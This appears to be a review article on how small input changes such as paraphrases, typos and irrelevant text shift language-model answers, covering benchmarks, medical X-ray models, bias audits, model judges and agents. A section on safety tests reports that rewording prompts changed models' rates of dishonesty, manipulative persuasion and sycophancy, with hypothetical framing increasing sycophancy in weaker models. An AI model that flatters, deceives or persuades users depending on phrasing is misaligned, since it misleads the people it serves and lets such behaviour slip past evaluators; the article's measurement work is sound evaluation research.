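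Part of the link is arithmetic, because a given shift in log-odds changes s most when s is near 0.5. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis in log-odds and again found a correlation of 0.21. When they simulated the same small shift on every question, the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04. They conclude that having more room to change does not fully explain why uncertain questions change more.

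That check is of limited value because the simulated shift was only −0.19, while real effects can be much larger and go in both directions. A handful of runs also can't detect changes on near-certain questions. If the log-odds fall from 8 to 6, s falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9975, and nearly every run is still correct. A simulation with large random shifts in both directions would be a fairer comparison.

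Hu and colleagues got much better predictions from the margin in their experiment with rewrites. They could read the margin from the model, and they started only from right answers, so every flip made a right answer wrong. A developer using a hosted model that gives long answers has to estimate uncertainty from repeated runs instead.

### Scores that try to predict failures

Four studies propose other ways to predict failures or measure stability, but none tests whether its score identifies the questions that small input changes affect most.

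Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, calculate a safety margin for the model's final internal vector. It estimates how far the vector can move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a chosen amount ε:

safety margin = ε / √(Σᵢ pᵢ² × ‖wᵢ − μ‖²)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is the list of output weights that produces its score, and μ is the probability-weighted average of these lists. With two candidate tokens, the formula reduces to ε / (√2 × p(1−p) × d), where d is the distance between their weights. The safety margin is smallest when the two are equally likely, as it should be.

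The safety margin can mislead when there are many candidate tokens. If 100 tokens are equally likely, the margin is about seven times as large as for a tie between two tokens at the same distance from μ, even though the slightest shift could change which token ranks first. This happens because the formula limits how much the probabilities change overall, not whether the top token changes. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show the same problem. Over 309 varied prompts, the safety margin had a correlation of 0.95 with how evenly the model spread its probabilities and −0.40 with the top token's lead. It rose with the lead only in a separate set of confident predictions (0.62).

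Liu and colleagues also used the safety margin to choose prompts. Worst-case accuracy under perturbation was 25 percent with the original prompts, 40 percent with prompts that made the target answer most probable, and 65 percent with prompts chosen for both accuracy and safety margin. The safety margin may help developers choose prompts, but a stable answer can still be wrong. On one maths problem, adding "(7 days)" to the question reduced accuracy from 100 percent to zero and raised the safety margin from 8 to 47.

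Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, look for weak points within a single answer. They add a little noise to the vectors that represent the text and measure how much the probability of each written token changes. In one logic puzzle, Llama-3.1-8B had to track football players who swapped positions. It began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.25 because "After" or "Now" would have done just as well. Noise barely changed that probability. The model also wrote, wrongly, that Claire was now "left" midfielder. "Left" had a probability of 0.77, but this fell to 0.70 in one of the noisy versions. In this example, sensitivity to noise pointed to the mistake, whereas low probability would have flagged the harmless "At".

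Wen and colleagues tested this on maths and logic answers that contained an error, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their best method ranked the first wrong sentence among the most sensitive 10 percent of sentences in 34 to 45 percent of the answers. Ranking by low token probability found it in only 15 to 27 percent. For factual errors in biographies, however, comparing repeated answers worked much better. It scored an erroneous claim above a correct one 78 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 59 to 68 percent for the sensitivity method. The researchers note that their scores may not be comparable across questions. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

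The score that Hiremath and Hiremath propose is meant to catch overconfidence:

score = S − λH

S is the average difference between the model's answer probabilities for the original prompt and for perturbed ones. H is the entropy of the answer probabilities, which is high when the model spreads probability widely across answers, and λ is a weight. A high score means that small edits change the probabilities a lot even though the model appears confident. The score reportedly ranks a wrong answer above a right one 74 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 66 to 69 percent for agreement between repeated answers.

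This evidence is weak because Hiremath and Hiremath do not name the model or the datasets, and the higher figures come from a model they also trained to be more stable. Without the extra training, the figure for question answering falls from 74 to 62 percent, the same as for the ordinary model. Their proof that a low score limits the worst-case risk also contains an error. They conclude from λH ≥ ψ(H), where ψ is a function of the entropy, that −ψ(H) ≤ −λH, but negating both sides reverses the inequality.

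*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) introduces PromptSET, a task of predicting from a question's wording alone whether Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-NeMo will answer it correctly. It contains 11,469 questions with nine rewordings each. On questions from TriviaQA, the best method, a trained text classifier, was right about 66 percent of the time.

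The best accuracy at predicting whether a model would answer a prompt correctly was 71 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. But the published figures imply that the models answered only about 11 percent of these prompts correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right 89 percent of the time. Asking a model whether it could answer didn't help much either, since Llama predicted success for more than nine prompts in ten. The prediction task also mixes difficulty with fragility, because a question that a model gets wrong in all ten wordings may be easy to predict even though it isn't sensitive to wording.

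### Larger models

Since fragile cases are hard to find in advance, developers may prefer to make the whole model less sensitive. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen 3, which newer models have since overtaken. The table shows how often the answer to the original wording differed from the majority vote.

| Parameters | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Mismatch, GSM8K (%) | Mismatch, TruthfulQA (%) | Mismatch, SimpleQA (%) |
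|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7 | 17.7 | 21.9 | 9.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1 | 11.4 | 23.1 | 21.8 |
| 4 billion | 90.8 | 5.7 | 19.0 | 20.3 |
| 8 billion | 93.2 | 4.8 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| 14 billion | 94.6 | 3.3 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| 32 billion | 94.2 | 4.1 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

Larger models were generally steadier, though the 32-billion-parameter model was no steadier than the 14-billion one on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The smallest model's low rate on SimpleQA is not a sign of robustness, because the model answered almost none of the questions correctly, so its results could only switch between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

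On GSM8K, a user of the largest model will see far fewer changed answers than a user of the smallest, mainly because the largest model gets fewer questions wrong. If the results for the original wording and for the majority vote had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on 47 percent of the questions for the smallest model and 12.5 percent for the largest. The actual mismatch rates were 37 percent and 33 percent of those figures, respectively.

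### More reasoning

Long reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more accurate and more consistent on average, but Faghih and colleagues still found considerable instability. Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they asked gpt-4.1 to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting).

| Benchmark | Mean absolute change (points) | Worst-tail degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|
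| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 → 1.3 | 19.7 → 6.4 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 → 1.7 | 11.8 → 7.6 |

The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA, probably because reasoning step by step can expose an arithmetic mistake but can't supply a fact the model fails to recall.

At the low reasoning setting, gpt-5.4 wrote only about 130 reasoning tokens per MMLU-Pro question, yet its accuracy without gibberish rose from 81.2 to 87.9 percent. Both measures of sensitivity fell sharply, to nearly the level of gpt-5.5. Some of this drop is again due to higher accuracy, which leaves fewer questions in doubt.

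Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not further reduce worst-tail degradation for either gpt-5.4 or gpt-5.5. At high effort, gpt-5.4 had largely stopped making calculation errors under gibberish, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. A model that misreads the question can get every later step right and still give the wrong answer. Smaller models levelled off in a similar way in the experiments on reasoning steps described earlier, although the proof offered for that pattern does not hold.

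Irrelevant text can also change how long a model reasons. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b averaged 2,041 reasoning tokens without gibberish in the input and 1,631 with it, about a fifth fewer, but its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. gpt-5.4 wrote slightly more reasoning tokens with gibberish.

### Training stages

Training that improves a model's answers can also make it more sensitive. Zhang and colleagues compared two base models, trained mainly to predict text, with versions post-trained to act as assistants. They added 1,000 tokens of gibberish to 500 MMLU questions and read the probability of the right option directly, which avoids sampling noise.

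| Model | Average probability of the right option (%) | Mean absolute change (points) | Worst-tail degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, post-trained | 73.8 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| gemma-4-12B, base | 58.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| gemma-4-12B, post-trained | 78.5 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

Olmo-3-7B's developers publish intermediate versions of the model, which show in more detail how sensitivity changed during training. Sensitivity grew during pretraining as the model improved. It jumped at the start of midtraining, a later phase with a different mix of data, and then settled at a lower level. Fine-tuning on example answers barely changed performance but made the model considerably more sensitive. Training on preferences between answers then increased both performance and sensitivity.

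The choice of midtraining data may also affect sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of Olmo that started from the same checkpoint. The version midtrained on question-and-answer data had a mean absolute change of 6.5 points, and the one midtrained on maths, code and reasoning had 5.2. The two performed similarly. The version trained on the final mixture performed best and was the most sensitive, at 6.9 points. Each mixture had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

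Post-training may increase sensitivity by making models more confident. In the earlier example of a close case, a typo lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.55 to 0.43. If post-training multiplied every difference between scores by four, the same typo would lower it from 0.69 to 0.23. On clear cases, a typo's effect would shrink, so the damage would be concentrated in fewer questions. This explanation fits gemma-4, whose worst-tail degradation grew much faster than its mean absolute change, better than it fits Qwen3.5. Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

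The setup also prevented the models from reasoning, because each had to choose an option immediately after a fixed phrase. A post-trained model would often write out some steps first, so these results don't show that post-training makes assistants less stable in ordinary use.

### Whether better performance means more stability

The finding in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* that prompts with higher average scores are more stable seems to contradict the results on post-training, but it concerns differences between instructions, not between models. One model, Qwen-plus, answered 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, and another, Grok-4-fast, scored the answers from 1 to 100. Across the instructions, the relationship was

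mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

and it accounted for 70 percent of the variance in the mean scores.

Simple arithmetic can produce such a line, because damage from rewriting lowers the mean and raises the spread at the same time. Suppose all 11 versions of an instruction score 93, so the standard deviation is zero. If rewriting then lowers six of those scores by 20 points each, the mean falls to 82.1 and the standard deviation rises to 10.0. The formula gives a mean of 82.8 for that standard deviation. The maximum score of 100 adds to the effect, because scores that average close to 100 can't vary much. Some damage was also to be expected, since the rewrites included vaguer instructions and unrelated background.

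Whether a more accurate model is also steadier depends on how it became more accurate. Larger models and longer reasoning brought higher accuracy and fewer changed answers. In the tests without reasoning, post-training also raised accuracy but made the changes larger. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to which of two models is steadier. In the main gibberish experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored slightly higher than gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, but its mean absolute change was more than twice as large.

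### Voting and rewording

Developers can also try to reduce sensitivity without changing the model, for example by asking the question in several wordings and taking the most common answer. Faghih and colleagues report the accuracy of this majority vote for 13 models on four benchmarks. It was higher than accuracy with the original wording in only 8 of the 52 model-benchmark combinations and lower in 39.

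Voting strengthens whichever result is already more common. If a model answers 60 percent of wordings correctly, independently of one another, a majority vote over nine wordings will be right 73 percent of the time. At 40 percent, the vote will be right only 27 percent of the time. This helps explain why voting almost never helped on SimpleQA, where even the best model answered fewer than 40 percent of the questions correctly. But on the factual benchmarks the vote was between labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", which grouped all wrong answers together. A vote between the answers themselves could do better, because a right answer given 40 percent of the time can still win if the wrong ones all differ.

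The original benchmark wording may also be too favourable a baseline. Real users write their own questions, so the accuracy they get is closer to the average over paraphrases. On GSM8K, voting beat that average for all 13 models, usually by 3 to 5 points. For GPT-4.1, voting raised accuracy from 89.7 to 93.6 percent, almost matching its 94.0 percent with the original wording.

The table gives fuller results for self-paraphrasing, in which the model rewords a SimpleQA question before answering it. The last column shows the share of attempted answers that were correct.

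| Model | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Not attempted (%) | Correct when attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 | 44 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 | 45 → 49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 | 19 → 15 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 | 5 → 5 |

With self-paraphrasing, GPT-4o was the only one of the seven models that gave fewer correct answers, but it also gave far fewer incorrect ones. Qwen 3 8B's incorrect answers, like GPT-3.5's, rose far more than its correct ones. Self-paraphrasing seems to affect how readily a model answers more than it affects the model's knowledge. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

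Another option is to make the prompt more specific. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* found that instructions with high scores and low variation tended to contain technical terms and explicit directions. For example, "Validate function parameters" is less ambiguous than "Check the inputs". The researchers' program for rewriting prompts this way reduced the variance of scores on programming tasks by 40.7 percent. But the program has to infer what the user meant, and a wrong inference could make the model consistently answer the wrong question.

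### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to different wordings. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tried this with MedGemma-4B, a small model that answers questions about medical images. They first trained it only to give matching probabilities for each pair of paraphrases. The model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, which is perfectly consistent and useless. They then added a second term to the training objective:

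loss = difference between the two paraphrases' probabilities + λ × error on the correct answers

The coefficient λ controls how much accuracy counts. The training changed only a set of added weights, about 0.1 percent of the model's size.

On 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, the flip rate between paraphrases fell from 14.6 to 4.4 percent, while accuracy fell from 84.2 to 82.3 percent, a difference of three questions. The benefit partly carried over to 250 questions from another source, where the flip rate fell from 13.6 to 7.8 percent and accuracy rose from 66.4 to 69.4 percent.

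For their evaluation, Sadanandan and Behzadan selected pairs that were prone to flip, with margins close to zero before training. Almost any retraining would move some of those margins away from zero and reduce the number of flips, even if the model still treated the paraphrases differently. The change in the margin difference between paraphrases is therefore better evidence than the drop in flips. On average, that difference fell from 1.63 to 0.33 on the chest X-ray questions and from 1.08 to 0.35 on the second set.

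## Evidence from medicine, bias audits, automated grading and safety tests

Most of the experiments so far used benchmark questions, where a changed answer harms nobody. Researchers have also looked for case-level changes in models that read X-rays, grade text or act on a customer's behalf. Only some of these studies reran identical inputs, so in the others sampling noise or near-ties could account for part of the change.

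### Chest X-rays

Two doctors may ask about the same X-ray in different words, one about a pneumothorax and the other about a collapsed lung. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tests how often such rewording changes a model's answer. It uses 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from Boston, Valencia and Hanoi, with 92,856 paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and GPT-5-mini kept only those it judged would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original question for every possible X-ray. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with 458 of a sample of 500 decisions.

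The table shows how often a paraphrase changed the answer. The second and third rows are versions of MedGemma-4B that the researchers retrained themselves.

| Model | Accuracy, Boston (%) | Flip rate, Boston (%) | Accuracy, Hanoi (%) | Flip rate, Hanoi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 88.3 | 6.7 | 57.2 | 12.7 |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers retrained | 89.9 | 4.2 | 74.7 | 8.5 |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers retrained | 84.3 | 3.3 | 53.5 | 5.8 |
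| MedGemma-27B | 76.7 | 10.6 | 57.6 | 12.4 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 82.9 | 9.9 | 83.9 | 12.4 |

The model RadFM had the highest flip rate on the Boston questions, at 36.8 percent. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had rates of 19.3 and 22.8 percent, but they answered only the 500 questions that had caused the most flips in other models, so their rates aren't comparable with the rest.

The version with all layers retrained had the lowest flip rate in both cities, yet it answered barely half of the Hanoi questions correctly. LLaVA-Rad flipped twice as often in Hanoi but answered 84 percent of the questions correctly.

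Flips in opposite directions also partly cancel here. Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 clear flips by MedGemma-4B, 94 from yes to no and 64 from no to yes. A hospital that tracked only the number of positive findings would see 30 fewer. The models used greedy decoding or similar settings, and the researchers describe no repeated runs, so some of these flips may be near-ties.

### Stable answers without the image

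A model that doesn't use the X-ray can still give the same answer to every wording of a question. To check for this, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank image in one test and with a different patient's X-ray in another. The table shows the results for questions about whether a finding is present.

| Model | Flip rate with the X-ray (%) | Same answer with a blank image (%) | Different answer with another patient's X-ray (%) | Flip rate with a blank image (%) |
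|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2 | 66.4 | 30.8 | 44.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4 | 85.0 | 19.6 | 15.2 |
| CheXagent | 28.1 | 71.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 |

MedGemma-27B gave the same answer without the image in 85 percent of cases, but that figure alone does not prove that it ignores X-rays. If a finding is absent in 85 percent of patients, a model that reads every X-ray perfectly and answers "no" when it has no image will also give the same answer in 85 percent of cases.

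The last column is better evidence. Without an image, MedGemma-4B's flip rate more than doubled, while MedGemma-27B's rose only to 15.2 percent. Most of the larger model's consistency therefore doesn't depend on the X-ray.

Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest a general trade-off between stability and use of the image, but three models are too few to establish one. CheXagent flipped most often and still kept more of its answers than MedGemma-4B. The two tables also differ on which MedGemma model is steadier, probably because they use different sets of questions and count flips differently. But MedGemma-27B's results show that a low flip rate is not evidence that a model is using the image.

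Reducing flips does not have to make a model rely less on the image. The researchers traced some of MedGemma-4B's flips to one internal feature, which is strongly active for formal questions such as "Is cardiomegaly present?" and almost inactive for "Big heart?" When it is active, the model is less likely to report a finding. Setting the feature to zero reduced the flip rate from 15.6 to 10.8 percent and accuracy from 78.2 to 76.9 percent. The share of answers that stayed the same with a blank image also fell, from 66.4 to 63.1 percent. Switching off another feature with similar activity had almost no effect.

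### Bias audits

Bias audits compare how a model treats different groups of people, so an average over all groups can hide the differences they are meant to measure. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, developed a method called AUGMENT that rewrites test questions in five ways: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a formal style, and African American English. They applied it to BBQ, a test of whether models rely on stereotypes. A typical BBQ question describes two people from different groups and asks which one did something. If the text doesn't give the answer, the model should say it can't tell.

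GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the paraphrases, and automatic filters checked them. The nine models tested each had at most 12 billion parameters, and much stronger models now exist. The table shows relative changes in accuracy.

| Model | Questions | Rewording | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | All | All five types | −0.12% |
| Llama-3-8B | All | Formal style | +1.92% |
| Llama-3-8B | All | Synonyms | −1.6% |
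| Gemma3-12B | All | All five types | −0.73% |
| Gemma3-12B | Disability | Active or passive voice | −7.34% |
| Gemma3-12B | Sexual orientation | Active or passive voice | +3.1% |

If Gemma3-12B had answered 80 percent of the disability questions correctly, a relative fall of 7.34 percent would lower its score to about 74 percent. Paraphrases of no specified type produced smaller changes of −3.49 percent for disability and +0.22 percent for sexual orientation.

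The contrast between disability and sexual orientation is less reliable than it looks because it comes from voice changes, the type of paraphrase that the filters handled worst. In a sample about gender identity, human checkers accepted only 43 percent of the voice changes that had passed the filters, compared with 93 percent of the formal rewrites. Some of the faulty rewrites added synonyms or dropped relevant content, so the right answer may have changed. The two results are also striking examples from 45 combinations of group and rewording for this model, some of which would show large shifts by chance. Chataigner and colleagues report significance tests for the whole dataset but no repeated runs in the main text.

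The opposite shifts for Llama-3-8B were measured with better paraphrases, at least for formal style, but they are small. They are also averages over thousands of questions, so they don't show how many individual answers changed. A fall in accuracy on disability questions doesn't necessarily mean more prejudice, because the wrong answers might follow a stereotype or contradict it. BBQ has a separate bias score for that.

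### Language models as judges

Researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers, as Zhang and colleagues did in the gibberish experiment. If the grading model is inconsistent, the model being tested can appear sensitive to small input changes even when its answers are stable.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for contradictions in a language model's verdicts on summaries of the same article. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral Small 3.1) compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles, two at a time. Verdicts are contradictory if a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Eight summaries form 56 groups of three, and such cycles occurred in only 0.8 to 4.1 percent of the groups, depending on the judge and the criterion. Yet 33 to 67 percent of the articles had at least one cycle.

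Much of this contrast arises because each article has 56 groups in which a judge's judgments could form a cycle. If cycles occurred independently in 0.8 percent of groups, 36 percent of articles would have at least one. Llama-3.1-70B had that cycle rate when judging coherence, and 33 percent of articles had at least one cycle.

For Mistral Small, the cycles were concentrated in fewer articles. If cycles occurred independently, its rate of 4.1 percent on the same criterion would put at least one in 90 percent of articles, but only half had one. On the worst article, 17 of the 56 groups formed cycles. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would produce 14 on average, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20. A single odd verdict can cause several cycles, though. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except that it prefers the last to the first, that one verdict creates six cycles.

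Gupta and Kumar asked about each pair three times but used only one prompt per criterion, so the study measures inconsistency on unchanged inputs. Random variation in judgments of near-equal summaries could explain many of the cycles.

They also propose a warning signal for individual grades on a scale from 1 to 5. Using articles with known human scores, they find a distance q such that the human score lies within q of the judge's score at least 90 percent of the time. For a new summary, they list all the scores within q of the judge's score and treat a long list as a sign of doubt. Across all judges and criteria, the correlation between the length of the list and the judge's actual error was 0.58.

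The length of the list is a poor guide to the individual summary, because q is the same for every summary under a given judge and criterion, so the length depends only on the score. With q = 1, a score of 3 always gives the list 2, 3, 4, and a score of 5 always gives 4, 5. The correlation between length and error is 0.58 overall but only −0.01 to 0.34 within each criterion, so most of it comes from differences between criteria. Gupta and Kumar conclude that documents are hard to grade when different judges produce long lists for them, but the judges may only have given those documents similar scores.

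### Small changes to a judge's instructions

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested perturbations directly. They gave seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, four versions of the same grading instructions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates the quality of an exam from the ability of the students. For each version of the instructions,

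probability of a score of k or higher = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

θ is the quality of the text or image the judge is grading, and it is the same for all four versions. Each version has its own α, which describes how sharply it separates good work from bad, and its own βₖ, the quality above which a score of k or higher is more likely than not.

Choi and colleagues derive two measures from the model. The first is how much the spread in quality among items with the same score differs between the four versions. They accept a difference of up to 10 percent. Four equally erratic versions would pass this test because their spreads would be the same, so a second measure is needed. It is the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not due to uncertainty in the estimates, and they require it to be at least 0.7.

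No judge passed both tests on all 20 combinations of benchmark and criterion. GPT-4o came close on summaries, passing on relevance, consistency and fluency but failing on coherence. Image judges were the most sensitive to the instructions. Their spread differed by 16 to 132 percent between versions of the instructions, but the second measure was high, at 0.80 to 0.96. Choi and colleagues conclude that these judges order images reliably when the prompt stays the same.

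The order may still be wrong, because the judges' scores had almost no correlation with human ratings of the same images, compared with correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 for text. As with the X-ray models, a repeatable result may have little to do with what the user wants to know.

The judges ran at temperature zero, but the study has no comparison with reruns of unchanged instructions. Even four runs of the same prompt might give somewhat different results on the first measure, so it's unclear how many of the judges failed because of the typos, line breaks and synonyms.

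### Tests for dishonesty and flattery

Safety tests often look for behaviour that should rarely or never occur, so one bad answer can matter more than the average. In a small exploratory project in mid-2026, researchers rewrote seven prompts in 26 ways and gave them to 14 models. The prompts came from three tests, which measured dishonesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered each original prompt 20 times and each rewritten one four times.

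The effects differed in size and direction between models and tests, so the averages showed few clear trends. One was that presenting a request as hypothetical increased sycophancy, mainly in less capable models. In the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed almost all the models' scores more than rerunning the original did. The other two tests gave weaker evidence that rewording had a larger effect than rerunning.

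Seven prompts are too few to support general conclusions about safety tests. Four runs are also too few to measure a single effect well, since the observed rate of a behaviour that occurs half the time would typically be off by 25 percentage points. Some rewrites changed the tone or framing, which might reasonably alter a model's reply, so not all of them are strictly perturbations.

Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on one wording. If a model behaves dishonestly under 5 percent of the wordings people use, a test with one randomly chosen wording will miss the problem 95 percent of the time. With 26 wordings chosen independently, the chance of missing it falls to 26 percent.

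### Agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also tested five paraphrases of each task.

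Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the results. The table shows four of the 15 agents, with their outcome consistency (the average of (2s − 1)² over tasks) and prompt robustness (the ratio of accuracies described earlier). The third column converts outcome consistency into the share of tasks on which two runs gave different results.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Two runs disagree | Prompt robustness |
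|---|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 8% | 0.90 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 28% | 0.96 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 17% | 0.76 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 13% | 0.83 |

The agent in the second row had the highest prompt robustness of the 15 agents but the lowest consistency. Paraphrasing barely changed its average accuracy, yet two attempts at the same task ended differently more than a quarter of the time. Prompt robustness alone would make it look like the most dependable agent in the study. The agent in the last row was consistent mainly because it nearly always failed.

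The consistency figures correct a mistake in an earlier version of the study. The old formula scored any task with mixed results as zero, even one with four successes in five runs. The corrected formula gives that task 0.36. This score is based on the five observed runs rather than the underlying chance of success, so an agent that succeeded at random half the time would still score 0.2 on average.

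Prompt robustness ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Most agents were more robust to simulated technical faults, such as tool timeouts, than to paraphrased instructions. Paraphrasing reduced performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because τ-bench leaves an agent few possible actions, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading of the instructions can lead to a completely different web search.

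An agent could partly make up for inconsistency by recognising the tasks it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. Recent models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not reliably better at telling successes from failures. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and reports 70 percent confidence every time estimates its average perfectly but gives no warning about any particular task. Across the 15 agents, a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure 54 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

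The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger ones have since appeared. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable overall.

### Where errors average out

Model judges are reliable enough for some purposes even when many of their individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose a judge picks the better of two summaries 60 percent of the time, independently for each article. Over 1,000 articles, it will almost certainly identify the better summarising system. If it graded essays with the same accuracy, a student who received a single verdict would have a 40 percent chance of getting a wrong one.

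Using more articles makes the total more accurate only if the errors are independent. If a phrase in the instructions makes the judge favour long summaries, it does so on all 1,000 articles, and the bias remains in the total. Similarly, asking more questions about a group in a bias audit reduces random error, but doesn't remove the effect of a rewording that lowers accuracy for the whole group.

Errors don't average out for a patient who gets one reading of an X-ray, or for a customer whose booking an agent cancels by mistake. They don't average out in a safety test either, because a dangerous answer is still dangerous even if the model also gives a hundred honest ones.

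For Rabanser and colleagues, how much unreliability is acceptable depends on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. They say an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 percent of tasks may be useful as an assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone. The check also has to be able to catch the error. A programmer can run suggested code, but to verify a model's "no", a doctor has to read the X-ray again.

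## How to design and report a per-case sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis should start from the decision it will inform, because how much sensitivity is acceptable depends on how the model will be used. A buyer choosing between two models for a large, mixed workload needs a precise average, which takes many cases and few runs of each. A hospital that wants to know which of its 50 standard questions a model answers dependably needs many runs of every question.

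*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators decide why they are testing and define exactly what they are measuring before they run any tests. For a per-case analysis, they should also write down beforehand how large a loss matters and how many such losses would be too many. Without these thresholds, anyone looking through hundreds of results can find a few alarming examples, or enough steady ones to seem reassuring.

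Designing the analysis also involves deciding whether the results should describe only the tested cases or also similar ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population they come from. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be in the test. A company whose model answers the same 400 questions every day needs only the first, but a public chatbot will mostly receive questions that weren't in any test.

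### Choosing cases and perturbations

Both the cases and the perturbations should come from expected use. Old messages and logs show what people ask, how often they mistype and what irrelevant text surrounds a request. The analyst should oversample rare cases where errors would do serious harm, then weight them down when calculating averages.

For agents, some perturbations should affect tool results. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found agents significantly more sensitive to noise from tools than to noise in users' messages, which they could often repair with common-sense knowledge. Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, found that most agents coped better with simulated technical faults than with paraphrased instructions. The kind of fault may explain the difference, because an agent can detect a timeout and try again but may not notice a wrong value in a tool's reply. A test with only one source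 of noise could therefore miss the agent's main weakness.

The next step is to check that each variant has the same correct answer as the original. In the chest X-ray study, Sadanandan and Behzadan give the example of "Is there X?" and "Can X be ruled out?" A model that answers yes to the first and no to the second is consistent. Their automatic judge rejected 93.3 percent of the rewordings that used negation patterns. In their analysis by type, these rewordings also had the highest flip rate, 39.4 percent compared with 7 to 10 percent for the others. A lenient check could therefore change the overall result considerably.

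Even a few faulty variants can matter, because they are concentrated among the flips. Suppose 2 percent of variants change the right answer, and the model correctly changes its reply each time. If 4 percent of the sound variants also cause flips, about a third of all flips come from faulty variants. People should therefore check the variants with the largest effects as well as a random sample. They shouldn't know which variants changed the model's reply, or they may look harder for faults in those.

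An analyst who wants to know which kind of perturbation does more harm also has to compare perturbations of similar severity. If one is a missing comma and the other is a completely rewritten question, a difference in results could come from either the kind of change or its size. *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (2026) compared changes of wording, such as paraphrases and synonyms, with changes of presentation, such as formatting and reordering. It tested ten models on mathematics problems and multi-step questions. At comparable severity, wording changes altered the final answer more often in 64 of 68 test settings, by an average of 19.7 percentage points.

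The size of that gap is uncertain. It was 11.1 points without the Qwen models, it was not statistically significant under stricter assumptions, and a second model judge agreed only moderately with the first. Severity is also hard to put on one scale. If it is measured by the share of characters changed, reordering a list is a large change and replacing a word with a synonym is a small one, though the synonym may be more likely to mislead the model. Testing each kind of change at several levels of severity and reporting all the results makes the comparison depend less on any one scale.

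### Runs and scoring

The analyst should run the original prompt as often as the perturbed ones. If a case gets 40 runs and the chance of a correct answer is near 0.5, splitting the runs evenly gives the measured effect a variance of 0.025. Using 5 original runs and 35 perturbed ones more than doubles the variance, to 0.057. Running the original and perturbed prompts in random order keeps an update to a hosted model or a change in server traffic from being mistaken for an effect of the perturbation.

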